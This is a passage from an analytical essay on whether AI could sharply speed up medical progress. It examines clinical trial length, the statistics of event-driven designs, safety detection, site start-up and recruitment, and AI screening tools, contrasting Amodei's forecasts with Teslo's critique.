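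Testing drugs in parallel can also shorten the wait for a first treatment, although no individual drug moves faster. Suppose a drug that fails does so after four years of testing, and one that succeeds needs nine years. If companies tested candidates one at a time, each with a 10 per cent chance of success, they would go through an average of nine failures before the first success, so the average wait would be 45 years. If they tested ten at a time and started another ten whenever a whole batch failed, the average wait would be about 11 years. Real companies already test drugs in parallel, so the remaining gain is smaller. However many candidates they add, the wait can't fall below nine years, because a successful drug still needs that much testing.

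In a larger example, from *Can Financial Economics Cure Cancer?*, Lo (2021) imagines a fund that invests in 150 cancer drug programmes at once. Each programme costs $200 million, takes ten years and has a 5 per cent chance of success. If the programmes were independent, the fund would have a 98 per cent chance of at least three successes. It would need $30 billion at the start, and the first successes would still take ten years.

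Different drugs' chances of success may not be independent. *Improving the odds of drug development success through human genomics* (Hingorani, Kuan and colleagues, 2019) argues that when a drug fails in a late trial because it doesn't work, the trial has in effect shown that its target plays no part in the disease, so every other drug aimed at that target will fail too. Suppose ten drugs share a target that has a 20 per cent chance of playing a part in the disease, and each drug has a 50 per cent chance of working if it does. Each drug then has a 10 per cent chance overall. If those chances were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 65 per cent, but because the drugs share a target, it is only 20 per cent. Testing a hundred drugs against the same target would not raise it.

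Alzheimer's disease shows that many trials can produce little progress. *The highest clinical trial failure rate for any disease in modern medicine* counts 567 Phase 2 and Phase 3 trials between 2010 and 2026 and describes a field that "has tested widely and advanced little". Of the 497 trials it classifies by mechanism, 153 targeted amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains. That was the largest group, but most of the trials targeted something else, so a mistake about amyloid can't explain all the failures. Researchers may also have understood the disease too poorly to choose good targets of any kind.

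AI could help here by proposing a wider range of targets, but Hebenstreit and colleagues warn that widespread use of a few dominant models could make research approaches more alike. A thousand AI-generated candidates based on the same mistaken theory would do very little to improve the odds of finding a treatment that works.

### Room for ten times as many trials

More candidates help only if someone can test them. The number of drugs in human testing at any moment equals the number that enter each year multiplied by the years each one stays. If 100 drugs enter each year and each stays for nine years, 900 are in testing at once. Ten times as many entrants would raise that to 9,000. If testing took only one year, the figure would be 1,000, barely more than at the start. (Failed drugs leave early, so the real numbers would be lower, but the comparison is much the same.)

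Shorter trials would thus free up much of the capacity that Amodei's forecast needs. But unless each trial also became smaller, ten times as many drugs would still need about ten times as many new participants each year.

Long waits for outcomes can also reduce throughput within a single trial. *Evaluating Efficiency of Platform Trials Under Delayed Outcomes Using Treatment Throughput* (2026) examines platform trials, in which treatments enter and leave under one protocol and share a control group. When an outcome takes longer to appear, the trial keeps recruiting during the wait, and some of those extra participants never contribute to the analysis. This lowers the expected number of treatments evaluated per 1,000 participants, which is the paper's measure of efficiency.

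Amodei himself has since put more weight on capacity. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he expects AI to greatly increase the number of candidates entering the regulatory pipeline, and writes that without reforms it will "simply jam or overload this system". The industry expects much more modest growth in the near term. According to Axios' *How AI is supercharging drug development* (2026), proprietary survey data suggest that the number of new drug development programmes could grow by more than 10 per cent in three to five years. Growth of that size would strain trial sites far less than a tenfold rise.

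### Learning that has to happen in order

Studies cannot run in parallel when the design of one depends on the result of another. Suppose researchers need three successive human studies of two years each to learn how to treat a disease. The first might show that a drug reaches the brain but that the dose is too low. The second might show that a higher dose helps only patients at an early stage, and the third would test the drug in those patients. The three studies would take six years, however many other diseases researchers worked on at the same time.

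Ruxandra Teslo, a geneticist by training who co-founded a project to increase the number of clinical trials, bases her reply to Amodei on this kind of learning in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026). She distinguishes large Phase 3 trials, which mainly validate a drug, from small early trials, which mainly help researchers learn something new. Most AI systems for drug development have learned from data on cells and animals, which predict human responses imperfectly. Teslo argues that AI would need much more data from human trials to design drugs that almost always work, and that this data would arrive only as fast as the trials could produce it.

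Amodei anticipates part of this objection and suggests that AI could choose better experiments, so that researchers learn more from the first round and need fewer afterwards. Better cell and animal models, or simulations, might also predict human results well enough to replace some rounds. In the example of three two-year studies, each round avoided would save two years, which faster laboratory research could not do. But someone would first have to check the predictions against results in people. Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon* describes the same circular problem with new biomarkers, because AI could help validate markers that make trials faster, but its training data would have to come from trials running at their current pace.

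AI could extract more from the decades of trial results and genetic data that researchers already have from living people, without waiting for a new trial. Hingorani and colleagues argue that studies of natural genetic variation can imitate a randomised trial, since chance decides which variants each person inherits. But existing records can't show how patients respond to an entirely new kind of drug, because nobody has measured that.

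At the average pace for 2011–2020, a third drug that had to wait for the lessons of two Phase 2 failures would win approval 22.3 years after the first drug entered human trials. Three drugs are only "a few tries", but they would take more than twice the upper end of Amodei's forecast.

### How short trials would have to be

To calculate how much delay is compatible with the forecast, suppose AI immediately raises the rate at which new treatments become ready for human testing to ten times the ordinary rate, and that trial capacity grows to match. Until the first of these treatments win approval, treatments developed earlier keep reaching patients at the ordinary rate. After that, each calendar year brings ten ordinary years' worth of treatments. With a one-year delay, the first ten years bring 1 + (9 × 10), or 91 ordinary years' worth.

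| Time from first human test to approval (illustrative) | Progress reaching patients in 5 years | In 10 years | In 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 41 ordinary years' worth | 91 | 141 |
| 5 years | 5 | 55 | 105 |
| 10 years | 5 | 10 | 60 |

Amodei is right that a constant delay does not reduce the eventual rate of progress. With a ten-year delay, patients would still receive 60 ordinary years' worth of treatments within 15 years, and 110 within 20. But whether the benefits arrive within his 5 to 10 years depends on the length of the delay. If trials and review take ten years, nothing that powerful AI discovers will be approved before the tenth year, and patients will see only ordinary progress until then.

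If each treatment succeeds on its first attempt, the lower end of his forecast, 50 years' worth of progress within ten years, allows a delay of about five and a half years, much longer than his figure of one year. If researchers need three successive rounds, each can take no more than about 22 months, including any review. Three two-year studies in a row would bring 46 years' worth, just short of the target. In his 2026 essay, Amodei puts the typical time in the US and European regulatory pipelines at seven to eight years. At that pace, ten years would bring between 28 and 37 years' worth of progress even if every drug worked the first time. That would be a very large improvement, but well short of the 50 to 100 years' worth he forecasts.

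Amodei expects trials to become shorter because he thinks much of their length comes from having to measure the effects of drugs that barely work. Teslo replies that he confuses a drug's chance of success with the time it takes to show that the drug works. Her example is osteoporosis, the disease that the bone tablet would treat. Rats whose ovaries have been removed lose bone much as women do after the menopause, and they predict drug responses unusually well. Phase 3 osteoporosis trials succeed about 84 per cent of the time, compared with about 58 per cent across all diseases. Yet they typically follow 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years, because researchers have to wait for enough fractures to occur.

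For diseases like this, patients would still wait years for the result even if AI reduced the number of attempts to almost one. Ageing is the extreme case. Amodei thinks AI-driven biology might double the human lifespan, but he adds in a footnote that researchers may not know within the 5 to 10 years whether they have done it.

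## Why must some trials last years?

The number of fractures a trial of the bone tablet needs depends mainly on how much the tablet lowers the risk. How long those fractures take to occur depends on how many people join and how often such people break bones. A much shorter trial can therefore prove the benefit of a more powerful drug, but the drug's harms may take just as long to find as those of a weak one.

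### How many events a trial needs

Statisticians often express a drug's benefit as a hazard ratio, the rate of events in the treated group divided by the rate in the control group. A hazard ratio (HR) of 0.5 means that treated people have fractures at half the rate, and a ratio of 1 means that the drug makes no difference. For two groups of equal size, the number of events needed, d, is

d = 4(z₁₋α/₂ + z₁₋β)² / (ln HR)²

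Here ln HR is the natural logarithm of the hazard ratio. The two z values come from the normal distribution and depend on the risks of error the sponsor will accept. The limit on the chance of a false alarm, α, is usually 5 per cent, counting errors in both directions, which gives a z value of 1.96. Power, 1 − β, is the chance of detecting an effect of the assumed size, and a power of 90 per cent gives a z value of 1.28.

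Oncostat's *Sample Size computation methods for survival endpoints* derives this formula, which David Schoenfeld published in 1983, from the uncertainty in a trial's result. With d events, the estimate of ln HR has a variance of about 4/d and so a standard error of about 2/√d. For a 90 per cent chance of a significant result, the true ln HR must be at least 3.24 (1.96 + 1.28) standard errors from zero, its value for a drug with no effect. Solving for d gives the formula.

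If the drug is useless, the next fracture is equally likely to come from either group. If the hazard ratio is 0.8, about 44 per cent of fractures come from the treated group, and it takes many fractures to distinguish that share from half. At a hazard ratio of 0.5, the share is only a third, which takes far fewer fractures to detect. The formula gives 844 fractures for a ratio of 0.8 and 88 for a ratio of 0.5.

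Suppose a trial has 10,000 participants, half in each group, and 2 per cent of the controls have a fracture each year. With a hazard ratio of 0.8, the controls have 100 fractures a year and the treated group has 80, so the trial takes 4.7 years to reach 844 fractures. With a ratio of 0.5, the two groups have 150 fractures a year in total, so the trial reaches 88 in seven months.

| Hazard ratio (illustrative) | Events needed | Time if all 10,000 start on one day | Time if 5,000 join each year, up to 10,000 |
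|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 844 | 4.7 years | 5.7 years |
| 0.7 | 331 | 1.9 years | 2.9 years |
| 0.5 | 88 | 7 months | 18 months |
| 0.2 | 17 | 7 weeks | 9 months |

These times are approximate. Excluding people from the calculation once they have had a fracture would add two or three months to the longest trial, and the formula is rough for as few as 17 events.

*Event‐Driven Type Design for Clinical Trials With Recurrent Events* describes this design as widely used. Sponsors analyse the results once the target number of events has occurred. The drawback, according to *Innovating Clinical Trials for Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis*, is that nobody knows in advance when the trial will finish. The sponsor also doesn't know the true hazard ratio. If it cautiously plans for 0.7 and the drug achieves 0.5, the trial will continue until 331 events have occurred, when 88 would have been enough, unless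 its rules allow it to stop early.

### What more participants can shorten

If everyone could start on the same day, doubling the trial to 20,000 people would cut it from 4.7 years to 2.3. But at 5,000 new participants a year, 20,000 people take four years to join, and doubling only cuts the trial from 5.7 years to 4.3. Beyond about 21,700 participants, only faster enrollment would shorten the trial, because the 844th fracture happens before anyone else can join. For the drug that halves fractures, enrollment already limits the trial at its planned size of 10,000, because the 88 fractures it needs occur before everyone has joined.

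Sponsors can also choose participants who are more likely to have an event. The trial still needs the same number of events, but they happen sooner. *Diabetes Mellitus and the Benefit of Antiresorptive Therapy on Fracture Risk* compares 15 trials of drugs that slow the breakdown of bone. Among women without diabetes who took a placebo, the rate of fractures outside the spine ranged from 18 to 60 per 1,000 women a year. A trial in women with the highest rate would record fractures about three times as fast as one in women with the lowest.

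To admit only the quarter of patients at highest risk, staff must screen four people for each one who joins, so a sponsor may lose in enrollment some of the time it saves in follow-up. *BioPETsurv*, a method for planning such trials, includes the cost of testing everyone the sponsor turns away. The result of such a trial also applies most directly to high-risk patients, who may be a small part of the market.

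When events are common, even a trial of a weak effect doesn't need an enormous number of participants. *Empirical Comparison of Win Ratio and Joint Frailty Models* plans a heart failure trial with a hazard ratio of about 0.85 for death or hospitalization. The trial needs 1,548 events, far more than the bone trial, but about 54 per cent of participants would have one during the study, so fewer than 2,900 people would be enough. The plan still allows three years for enrollment and another for observation.

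Enrolling more participants does not shorten the time a drug takes to work. Suppose the bone tablet needs a year to strengthen bone. A trial that followed 100,000 people for six months would record about 1,000 fractures, more than the formula requires for a hazard ratio of 0.8, but would find no difference between the groups. The formula does not account for this delay because it assumes that the hazard ratio stays constant. A larger trial measures the drug's effect more precisely during the period it covers, but does not show what happens afterwards.

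### The dispute over one-year trials

The argument between Amodei and Teslo about trial length became public in February 2026. Teslo says Amodei predicted, in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, that better drugs would shorten trials to one year. In the Dwarkesh Podcast transcript, Patel supposes that trials take a year, and Amodei says only that they will go "much faster than we're used to, but not infinitely fast". But Amodei's 2024 essay did put the delay at about a year per drug, so he and Teslo do disagree.

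The formula does not include a drug's chance of success, which supports Teslo's distinction between that chance and the length of the trial. If AI raised the share of drugs that work from 10 to 100 per cent, but each lowered fractures by only a fifth, every trial would still need 844 events.

Amodei's argument, though, is mostly about effect size, which is different from both. His example is the average cancer drug, which extends survival by only a few months. Effect size is in the formula and matters a great deal.

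Advanced cancer fits his argument well. Suppose that half the patients in the control group die within a year, and that the sponsor enrolls 500 patients a year until it has 1,000. A drug that cut the death rate by 20% (a hazard ratio of 0.8) would raise median survival from 12 months to 15. Its trial would need to record 844 deaths, which would take just over four years. A drug that halved the death rate would raise median survival to 24 months, and its trial would need only 88 deaths, which would take about 11 months under the same rules and at the same pace of enrollment.

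Teslo's main example is osteoporosis, where trials take three to five years despite a good animal model and a high success rate in Phase 3. The largest recent trial tested Merck's drug odanacatib. Among women without diabetes, those on the placebo had 21.7 fractures outside the spine per 1,000 women a year and those on the drug had 15.8, a ratio of 0.73. The formula gives 424 fractures for an effect of that size, and a trial of 10,000 women would take about 2.3 years after enrollment ended to record that many. If a drug halved the fracture rate instead, a trial of the same size would record enough fractures in six or seven months.

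Osteoporosis therefore shows that reliable drugs can still need long trials. A much more powerful drug might not need three to five years to prove that it prevents fractures in general, but the fractures that matter most are rarer. If one woman in 200 breaks a hip each year, a trial of a drug that halves that rate needs to follow 10,000 women for 2.3 years, plus the time it takes to enroll them. Teslo is right that waiting for uncommon events can take years even when the drug is very good.

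A trial also takes longer if the control group gets an effective treatment instead of a placebo. Teslo notes that sponsors must show an improvement on standard care. IFP's *Proxy Praxis* reports that the Harvard bone researcher Mary Bouxsein warned in 2008 that partly effective treatments were making it harder to prove the value of new ones. Suppose 2 per cent of untreated people have a fracture each year, an existing tablet halves that to 1 per cent, and a new tablet halves it again to 0.5 per cent. A trial of the new tablet against a placebo needs 22 fractures to show a benefit, which 10,000 people would have in about two months. A trial against the existing tablet needs 88, and because fewer participants would have fractures each year, 10,000 people would take 14 months to have that many.

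If the new tablet then becomes standard care, a trial of a successor that lowers the remaining risk by a fifth will need to record 844 fractures among people who rarely have them. With 10,000 participants, that would take almost 19 years. AI could therefore make some later trials longer by producing very good early drugs, at least where sponsors must compare each new drug with the best existing one.

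Trial length also affects which drugs sponsors test. Teslo counts only two candidates in late-stage development for osteoporosis and attributes the shortage to Phase 3 trials that cost $500 million to $1 billion. She cites a 2015 study of cancer research, which estimated that bringing a treatment to market one year sooner increases research investment by 7 to 23 per cent. Long trials can therefore reduce the number of treatments developed as well as delay each one, because companies invest elsewhere.

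Sponsors of bone drugs may no longer have to wait for fractures, because the FDA accepted hip bone density as a surrogate endpoint in December 2025. But bone density also takes time to change. *Monte Carlo Resampling Validates Use of Bone Mineral Density Change as Surrogate* (Dufault, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring the change over 24 months.

### What a large effect leaves unknown

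A reader who replied to Teslo at Asimov Press argued that a far more capable AI might design better drugs than her examples suggest. If every patient with a chronic disease were healthy by every available measure a few months after taking a new drug, the reader wrote, nobody would need 15 years of studies. This argument is persuasive for people who are ill when they start treatment, because their recovery is visible, but less so for prevention. Most people who join a trial of the bone tablet feel well, and if the tablet works they will continue to feel well, but so will most of those on the placebo.

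A dramatic early result also doesn't show how long the benefit lasts. *Strontium ranelate reduces the risk of vertebral fracture in young postmenopausal women* reports a trial in 1,649 women with weak bones and at least one previous spinal fracture. The drug reduced the risk of another by 49 per cent in the first year, by 41 per cent over three years and by 33 per cent over four. If the risk in the placebo group was about the same each year, these figures imply a reduction of only about 9 per cent in the fourth year. This estimate is rough, because the four-year figure could plausibly be anywhere from 19 to 45 per cent. Still, doctors who saw only the first year's result would have expected the drug to keep halving the risk.

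Harms are harder to find than benefits, and a more powerful drug doesn't make them easier to find. Odanacatib blocks cathepsin K, an enzyme that helps break down bone, and it reduced fractures of the hip, spine and other bones. But it also raised the risk of stroke. The Hospitalist reports a hazard ratio of 1.37, based on 324 strokes. Merck abandoned the drug after a 12-year programme that enrolled more than 16,000 women and, by IFP's estimate, cost about $1.6 billion in today's money.

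For a harm of that size, the formula gives 424 strokes, the same number as for the drug's benefit against fractures outside the spine, because a 37 per cent rise and a 27 per cent fall are equally large on a logarithmic scale. If odanacatib had been twice as good for bones, a trial of 10,000 women might have proved the benefit in seven months. But at the stroke rate in Merck's trial, it would have recorded only about 30 strokes, leaving the sponsor almost no chance of noticing the harm.

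The rats that make osteoporosis research so reliable would not necessarily have revealed the risk of stroke. *Beyond resorption-driven coupling* attributes the strokes to the enzyme's other role, in remodelling the walls of blood vessels. An animal that loses bone as women do can predict a drug's effect on bone well and still be a poor guide to its effect on arteries. AI might predict such a side effect from where the body uses the enzyme, and could then tell the sponsor what to look for, but measuring how often the harm occurs would still take a large trial.

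Even large trials can leave a drug's risks uncertain. Romosozumab, another bone drug, was tested in two pivotal trials with more than 11,000 participants in total. In one, which compared it with the older drug alendronate, the odds of a heart attack, stroke or similar event were 1.31 times as high with romosozumab. The other compared it with a placebo and found no difference. *Sclerostin and Cardiovascular Disease* cites a later analysis of four trials, which estimated the risk at 1.14 times the comparison group's, with a range from 0.83 to 1.57. That range includes both modest protection and serious harm.

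Some harms are so rare that a trial may not include a single case. If a drug causes a harm in a proportion p of people, the chance that none of n participants has it is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e⁻ⁿᵖ when p is small. That chance falls to 5 per cent when np is about 3, so if none of the n participants has the harm, researchers can be 95 per cent confident that its true frequency is below 3/n. This is the rule of three, which entered the medical literature in 1975, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. Ruling out a harm that affects one person in 1,000 takes 3,000 participants without a case, and ruling out one that affects one in 10,000 takes 30,000.

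The rule works best for harms that hardly ever happen without the drug. Strokes also happen without the drug, so researchers have to compare groups, which takes far more people. The rule also assumes that someone would have noticed the harm. When a trial reports no serious harms, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how carefully the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long.

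Regulators have set minimum numbers based on this reasoning. FDA's *The Extent of Population Exposure to Assess Clinical Safety* (1995), a guideline agreed with Europe and Japan and known as ICH E1, covers drugs intended for more than six months of use in conditions that are not life-threatening.

| People who take the drug, under ICH E1 | Number | Highest frequency of a harm still plausible if nobody has it |
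|---|---|---|
| For any length of time | About 1,500 | 0.2 per cent |
| For six months | 300 to 600 | 1 to 0.5 per cent |
| For one year | 100 | 3 per cent |

Under the guideline, trials do not have to describe harms that affect fewer than one person in 1,000, and only 100 people need to take the drug for a full year. If a harm begins after 11 months and affects one person in 50, there is about a 13 per cent chance that none of those 100 people would have it and the trials would miss it.

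Even so, the guideline conflicts with the idea of testing a long-term drug from start to finish in a year. Sponsors can usually apply for approval with six months of data, but in the United States they must supply the 12-month data before approval. The 100 people must take the drug at doses meant for ordinary use, which earlier trials have to establish. For the bone tablet, collecting the safety data would take all of Amodei's year, without counting Phase 1, enrollment or the end of the review. Regulators could change the rule, but they would then approve the tablet without knowing what a year of treatment does.

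They might reasonably accept that for some drugs. A patient who would otherwise die within months has little to lose from a harm that appears in the second year, and ICH E1 does not cover life-threatening diseases. For the conditions it does cover, it suggests more safety data when a drug's benefit is small or uncertain, or when healthy people take a drug to prevent disease and only a few of them benefit. In the interview with Patel, Amodei argues that much of the approval system was designed for drugs that barely work and often have serious side effects. A large benefit is a good reason to approve a drug with more uncertainty about its harms, but it does not reduce that uncertainty.

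### From infections to ageing

How long a trial must last also depends on the disease. *Predicting clinical trial duration via statistical and machine learning models* (Cho, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents data on 90,366 trials. Phase 3 trials lasted an average of 14.8 months for vaccines, 22.1 for infectious diseases, 26.9 for diseases of the brain and nervous system, and 58.6 for cancer. Individual trials varied widely within each group.

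A patient with pneumonia usually recovers or gets worse within days or weeks, so a trial of a new antibiotic only needs to follow each patient for a short time. If each patient needs a month of follow-up and the trial lasts 22 months, staff spend most of that time finding patients and running the study. The average for infectious diseases also includes chronic infections such as HIV, which need longer follow-up. Trials could finish sooner if the antibiotic were more effective, because they would need fewer patients, or if better organisation helped staff find patients faster.

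Cancer has the longest trials, although patients with advanced disease often die within a year or two. Small drug effects and slow enrollment can explain much of the length, and a strong drug would help with the first problem. Trials must run longer in patients who have had an early tumour removed, because a relapse may take years to appear. They must run longer still for the drugs that Amodei finds most exciting, which would attack a cancer at its earliest stage and stop it from ever growing. To prove that such a drug saves lives, researchers would have to wait until the cancers in the control group had grown.

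In Alzheimer's disease, researchers usually measure decline with tests of memory and daily function. If a drug slows that decline by 30 per cent, the gap between treated and untreated patients after six months is a third of what it will be after 18. The number of participants needed is inversely proportional to the square of that gap, so the six-month trial would need about nine times as many people, assuming that their scores vary as much. Even a drug that stopped the disease could not show a benefit until untreated patients had measurably declined. A drug that restored lost memory could show its effect much sooner, but Amodei himself thinks that existing damage may be very difficult to reverse.

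He is more hopeful about preventing the disease, but prevention would take longer to test. If treatment had to begin ten years before the first symptoms, researchers would have to wait about ten years for the controls to fall ill. Enrolling a million people would not shorten the wait.

How long a trial of an anti-ageing drug must last to show an effect on mortality depends partly on the participants' ages. Suppose 10,000 people aged 80 join a trial, and 5 per cent of the controls die each year. A drug that lowered the death rate by a fifth would produce a clear result in about two years. But slowing ageing might mean starting treatment at 40, when very few people die. If 0.2 per cent of the controls died in the first year, and the rate doubled every eight years, a trial of the same size would take about 19 years to show the same effect. Teslo expects that showing an effect on mortality or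 lasting health would mean following large numbers of people for decades, which is too pessimistic for mortality in old age.

Claims about lifespan take even longer to test. Researchers could show within months that a drug prevented most deaths among 80-year-olds, but confirming that it also let them live to 150, which Amodei thinks possible, would take 70 years.

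## How much time goes to opening trials and finding patients, and can AI cut it?

Sponsors typically need six to eight months to set up a trial at a hospital, and many trials then recruit patients more slowly than planned. Little of this time depends on how fast a disease progresses, so better organisation could in principle remove much of it. AI already speeds up several of the tasks involved, but speeding up a task shortens a trial only if that task was holding up the trial.

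### Opening the sites

A large trial of the bone tablet might need more than a hundred hospitals and clinics, which the industry calls sites. The sponsor first looks for sites with enough suitable patients. An ethics board reviews the protocol, and each site negotiates a contract and a budget with the sponsor. The contract settles questions such as who pays if the drug harms a participant and who may publish the results. The budget sets a price for each scan and blood test, and separates what the sponsor will pay from what the patient's insurer would cover anyway. Once these steps are done, the sponsor activates the site, which means the site can start enrolling patients.

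The offices that handle these steps often wait for one another. *Operation Trialblazer* (2026), a roadmap from the US Department of Health and Human Services for speeding up early trials, notes that some ethics boards don't look at a protocol until the IND is in effect. In trials without federal funding, each site may also run its own review, so dozens of boards can read the same protocol. According to CTTI, a US public–private partnership that studies trial methods, budget talks stall because sites often feel underpaid, while sponsors object to overheads and unexpected administrative costs. CTTI adds that a prestigious trial or a leading specialist may motivate both sides, so some of the delay may be due to their priorities.

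HHS estimates that ethics review, contracts and similar requirements can add up to 13 months before a trial enrolls anyone. It cites *Assessing Study Start-up Practices, Performance, and Perceptions* (2018), which reports a survey of about 400 companies by the Tufts Center for the Study of Drug Development (Tufts CSDD). The abstract gives an average of 5 to 6 months and does not mention 13. In the detailed results (Tufts CSDD, 2017), the average time from looking for a site to having it ready to enroll was 26 weeks for sites the company had used before and 36 weeks for new ones. Times varied so much that 13 months, or 56 weeks, is only a little over one standard deviation above the average for a new site. The 13-month figure is therefore realistic for a slow site but much too long for an ordinary one.

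Opening most of a large trial's American sites takes more than a year. Friends of Cancer Research's *Fast to Start, Slow to Scale* presents data from eight companies on pivotal cancer trials between 2020 and 2025. The first US site opened a median of 124 days after the sponsor approved the final protocol, and US sites took a median of 93 days to enroll their first patient, so the first American joined after about seven months. Sponsors needed 309 days after the first site opened to open three-quarters of the planned US sites, which they reached about 14 months after approving the protocol. Sites elsewhere started much later, at 308 days, but other regions then took only 34 to 126 days to reach three-quarters, by which point the American lead had largely or entirely disappeared. The companies blamed long budget negotiations, repeated local reviews and a lack of staff at the sites.

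HHS also contrasts activation times that "well exceed 160 days" with the 90 days that the National Cancer Institute (NCI) recommends. The 160-day figure comes from a 2018 survey in which 61 cancer centres reported a median of 167 days (Association of American Cancer Institutes, 2023). It was still about right in 2023, when the median was 170 days for industry trials and 180 for trials that the centres sponsored themselves (NCI, *Early phase oncology clinical trials*, 2026). Trials run by national networks took only 80 days, probably in large part because those networks share ethics review and standard terms.

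Some organisations already open trial sites much faster than others. The fastest third of companies in the Tufts survey opened new sites in 21 weeks on average, while the others took 42. Fox Chase Cancer Center's *Fox Chase's Study Activation Unit Showcases Work in Clinical Research Innovation* reports that the centre cut its median activation time by 182 days between 2021 and 2023 through a reorganisation that got departments to work together. Fox Chase must have been unusually slow to begin with, because 182 days is more than the typical centre took in total.

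If start-up takes six months in each of three phases, it adds up to a year and a half of the roughly nine years a drug spends in human testing. Sponsors do much of this work in the gaps between phases, so the 17 to 20 months of "white space" that IQVIA measured probably already include most of that time.

### Finding patients

Once a site is open, its staff compare patients with the trial's eligibility criteria, such as age, earlier fractures and other medicines. They can search some of this information by computer, but *Translating evidence into practice* notes that key details are often in doctors' free-text notes, which someone has to read. Patients who look suitable may need further tests. A doctor or nurse then explains the risks and the chance of receiving a placebo, and the patient decides whether to consent.

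Sponsors often overestimate how many people will join a trial. *What statistical methods are more appropriate for predicting recruitment* cites a review of 379 publicly funded British trials, of which 37 per cent missed their enrollment target and 20 per cent had to lower it. In two earlier British reviews, 44 and 69 per cent of trials missed their targets. Low enrollment can also end a trial. Of 19,191 heart and circulation trials in *Trends and Predictors of Premature Termination of Cardiovascular Trials*, 11.5 per cent stopped early. Low enrollment was the most common reason, given for 43 per cent of the early stops, or about one in twenty of all the trials. Participants in those trials had taken on the risks of a study that might never answer its question.

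The benefit of faster enrollment depends on how well the drug works. In the earlier example of the bone tablet, 5,000 people joined each year until the trial had 10,000. If AI doubled that pace, a trial of a drug that lowers fractures by a fifth would fall from 5.7 years to 5.2, because most of the time is spent waiting for fractures. A trial of a drug that halves fractures would fall from 18 months to 13. Faster enrollment would therefore shorten trials by a larger proportion if AI also produced stronger drugs, because follow-up takes up less of their trial time.

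### Changing the protocol after approval

Sponsors often change a protocol after the ethics board has approved it. In 2021–2022, Britain's research authority reviewed 7,175 substantial amendments and 2,674 new studies, according to *Methodological changes made to NIHR-funded randomised controlled trials*. An amendment before a site opens can be especially wasteful because staff may have to redo a budget or ethics submission they have just finished. AACI's *Accelerating Clinical Trial Activation* (2026) calls such changes a frequent cause of disruption.

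HHS states that 45 per cent of protocol amendments are somewhat or completely avoidable, and credits the number to one of its own studies. That study appears to be a literature review and expert survey by the consultancy ERG, so the number probably came from earlier research. *Acknowledging Cycle Time Impact from Protocol Amendments* (Applied Clinical Trials, 2016) reports a Tufts analysis of 984 amendments to protocols from 2010 to 2013. Sponsors and contractors classed 23 per cent of the amendments as completely avoidable and 22 per cent as somewhat avoidable. Many of the avoidable ones fixed design flaws, contradictions or eligibility criteria that few patients could meet, and about a third of all the amendments dealt with typographical errors.

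The 45 per cent figure is out of date. Getz, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *New Benchmarks on Protocol Amendment Practices, Trends and their Impact*, analysed 2,188 amendments and found that companies considered 77 per cent of them unavoidable, leaving 23 per cent that were avoidable. But the average number of amendments per protocol had risen from 2.1 to 3.3, so the number of avoidable ones hardly changed, from about 0.9 to 0.8. Almost all the growth was in amendments that companies said they couldn't avoid, often because a regulator had asked for a change or the company had altered its strategy. Companies were judging their own decisions, though, and better planning might have made some changes of strategy unnecessary.

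An amendment takes an average of 260 days from when the sponsor sees the need for it to the last approval. Sites can often carry on under the old version in the meantime, so the trial is not delayed by the full 260 days. The older Tufts analysis found that amended trials took about three months longer than others. Some of that difference may arise because long or difficult trials give sponsors more reasons to amend them. Even if amendments caused the whole delay, and each contributed equally, removing the avoidable 23 per cent of amendments would save an amended trial only about three weeks. The saving might be larger today, because amendments take much longer to put into effect than they did a decade ago.

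### What AI makes faster

Researchers have measured AI's performance most directly in matching patients to trials. TrialGPT, a system from the US National Institutes of Health, compares a patient's records with each eligibility criterion. According to *From matching to facilitation*, it assesses 87.3 per cent of criteria correctly, close to the performance of expert clinicians, and cuts screening time by more than 40 per cent. *AI-Driven Patient Screening for Clinical Trials in Pancreatic Cancer* tested three language models on 341 possible pairings of patients and trials, using the records of 85 patients. The models identified 83 to 92 per cent of the pairings that human reviewers had judged eligible. Current models are probably better, since the test used older ones such as GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

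Both results are about screening, and neither shows that a trial finished sooner. Suppose one eligible patient a month visits a clinic and the coordinator already finds them all. Halving the reading time would free the coordinator for other work but would not bring in more patients. If the coordinator was instead missing half of the eligible patients because there was no time to read their records, the same software could double enrollment. To find out which situation is more common, researchers would need to assign some sites to use the software and others to work as usual, then compare how many patients joined.

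*From matching to facilitation* argues that matching accuracy is no longer the main obstacle, because fewer than 5 per cent of adult cancer patients join trials, a share that has barely changed in two decades. But good matching software is too new for a twenty-year trend to be strong evidence against it. The obstacles patients face after a match support the argument better. HHS cites research in which more than 70 per cent of cancer patients were willing to take part, although fewer than 5 per cent received treatment in a trial. Many patients are treated at hospitals that don't offer trials. Others would have to travel a long way, or could lose Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, if the trial paid them. Their doctors may also have no paid time to explain a trial. AI could help a doctor find a suitable trial in seconds and could arrange transport, but someone would still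 have to pay for the transport.

Better site selection could shorten a trial more directly. About 11 per cent of the sites that sponsors choose never open, according to Tufts CSDD, and roughly half of those failures come from disagreements over budgets and contracts. Other sites open but enroll fewer patients than they promised. If a model predicted both problems, sponsors could focus on the sites that would enroll patients. Such a model needs records of how sites performed for many different sponsors, and AI can't make up for records that competitors keep to themselves. The Tufts survey, from 2017 and commissioned by goBalto, a vendor of trial start-up software, found no single source for these records, though about 90 per cent of sponsors wanted to pool them.

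Using AI to draft trial documents can save a lot of working time but less calendar time. A language model can draft a protocol, consent form or contract in minutes, but the document may then wait weeks for a reply. AI would save more if hospitals let it approve routine terms on their behalf, or if it found contradictions in a protocol before an ethics board saw them. It could also check draft eligibility criteria against patient records to show the sponsor, before the trial began, how many people qualified.

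Data cleaning has a clearer effect on the finish date, because some of it happens after the last patient's last visit. Staff look for missing or inconsistent values, ask the sites to correct them and then lock the database for analysis. Phase 3 trials now collect an average of 5.9 million data points, according to Drug Discovery News' *Nearly a third of clinical trial procedures may not drive results*. AI can check data as they arrive, so fewer problems remain at the end. Each day saved after the last visit brings the result a day closer, but the total saving can't exceed the time between that visit and the result, which is short compared with the years of enrollment and follow-up.

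### Formation Bio

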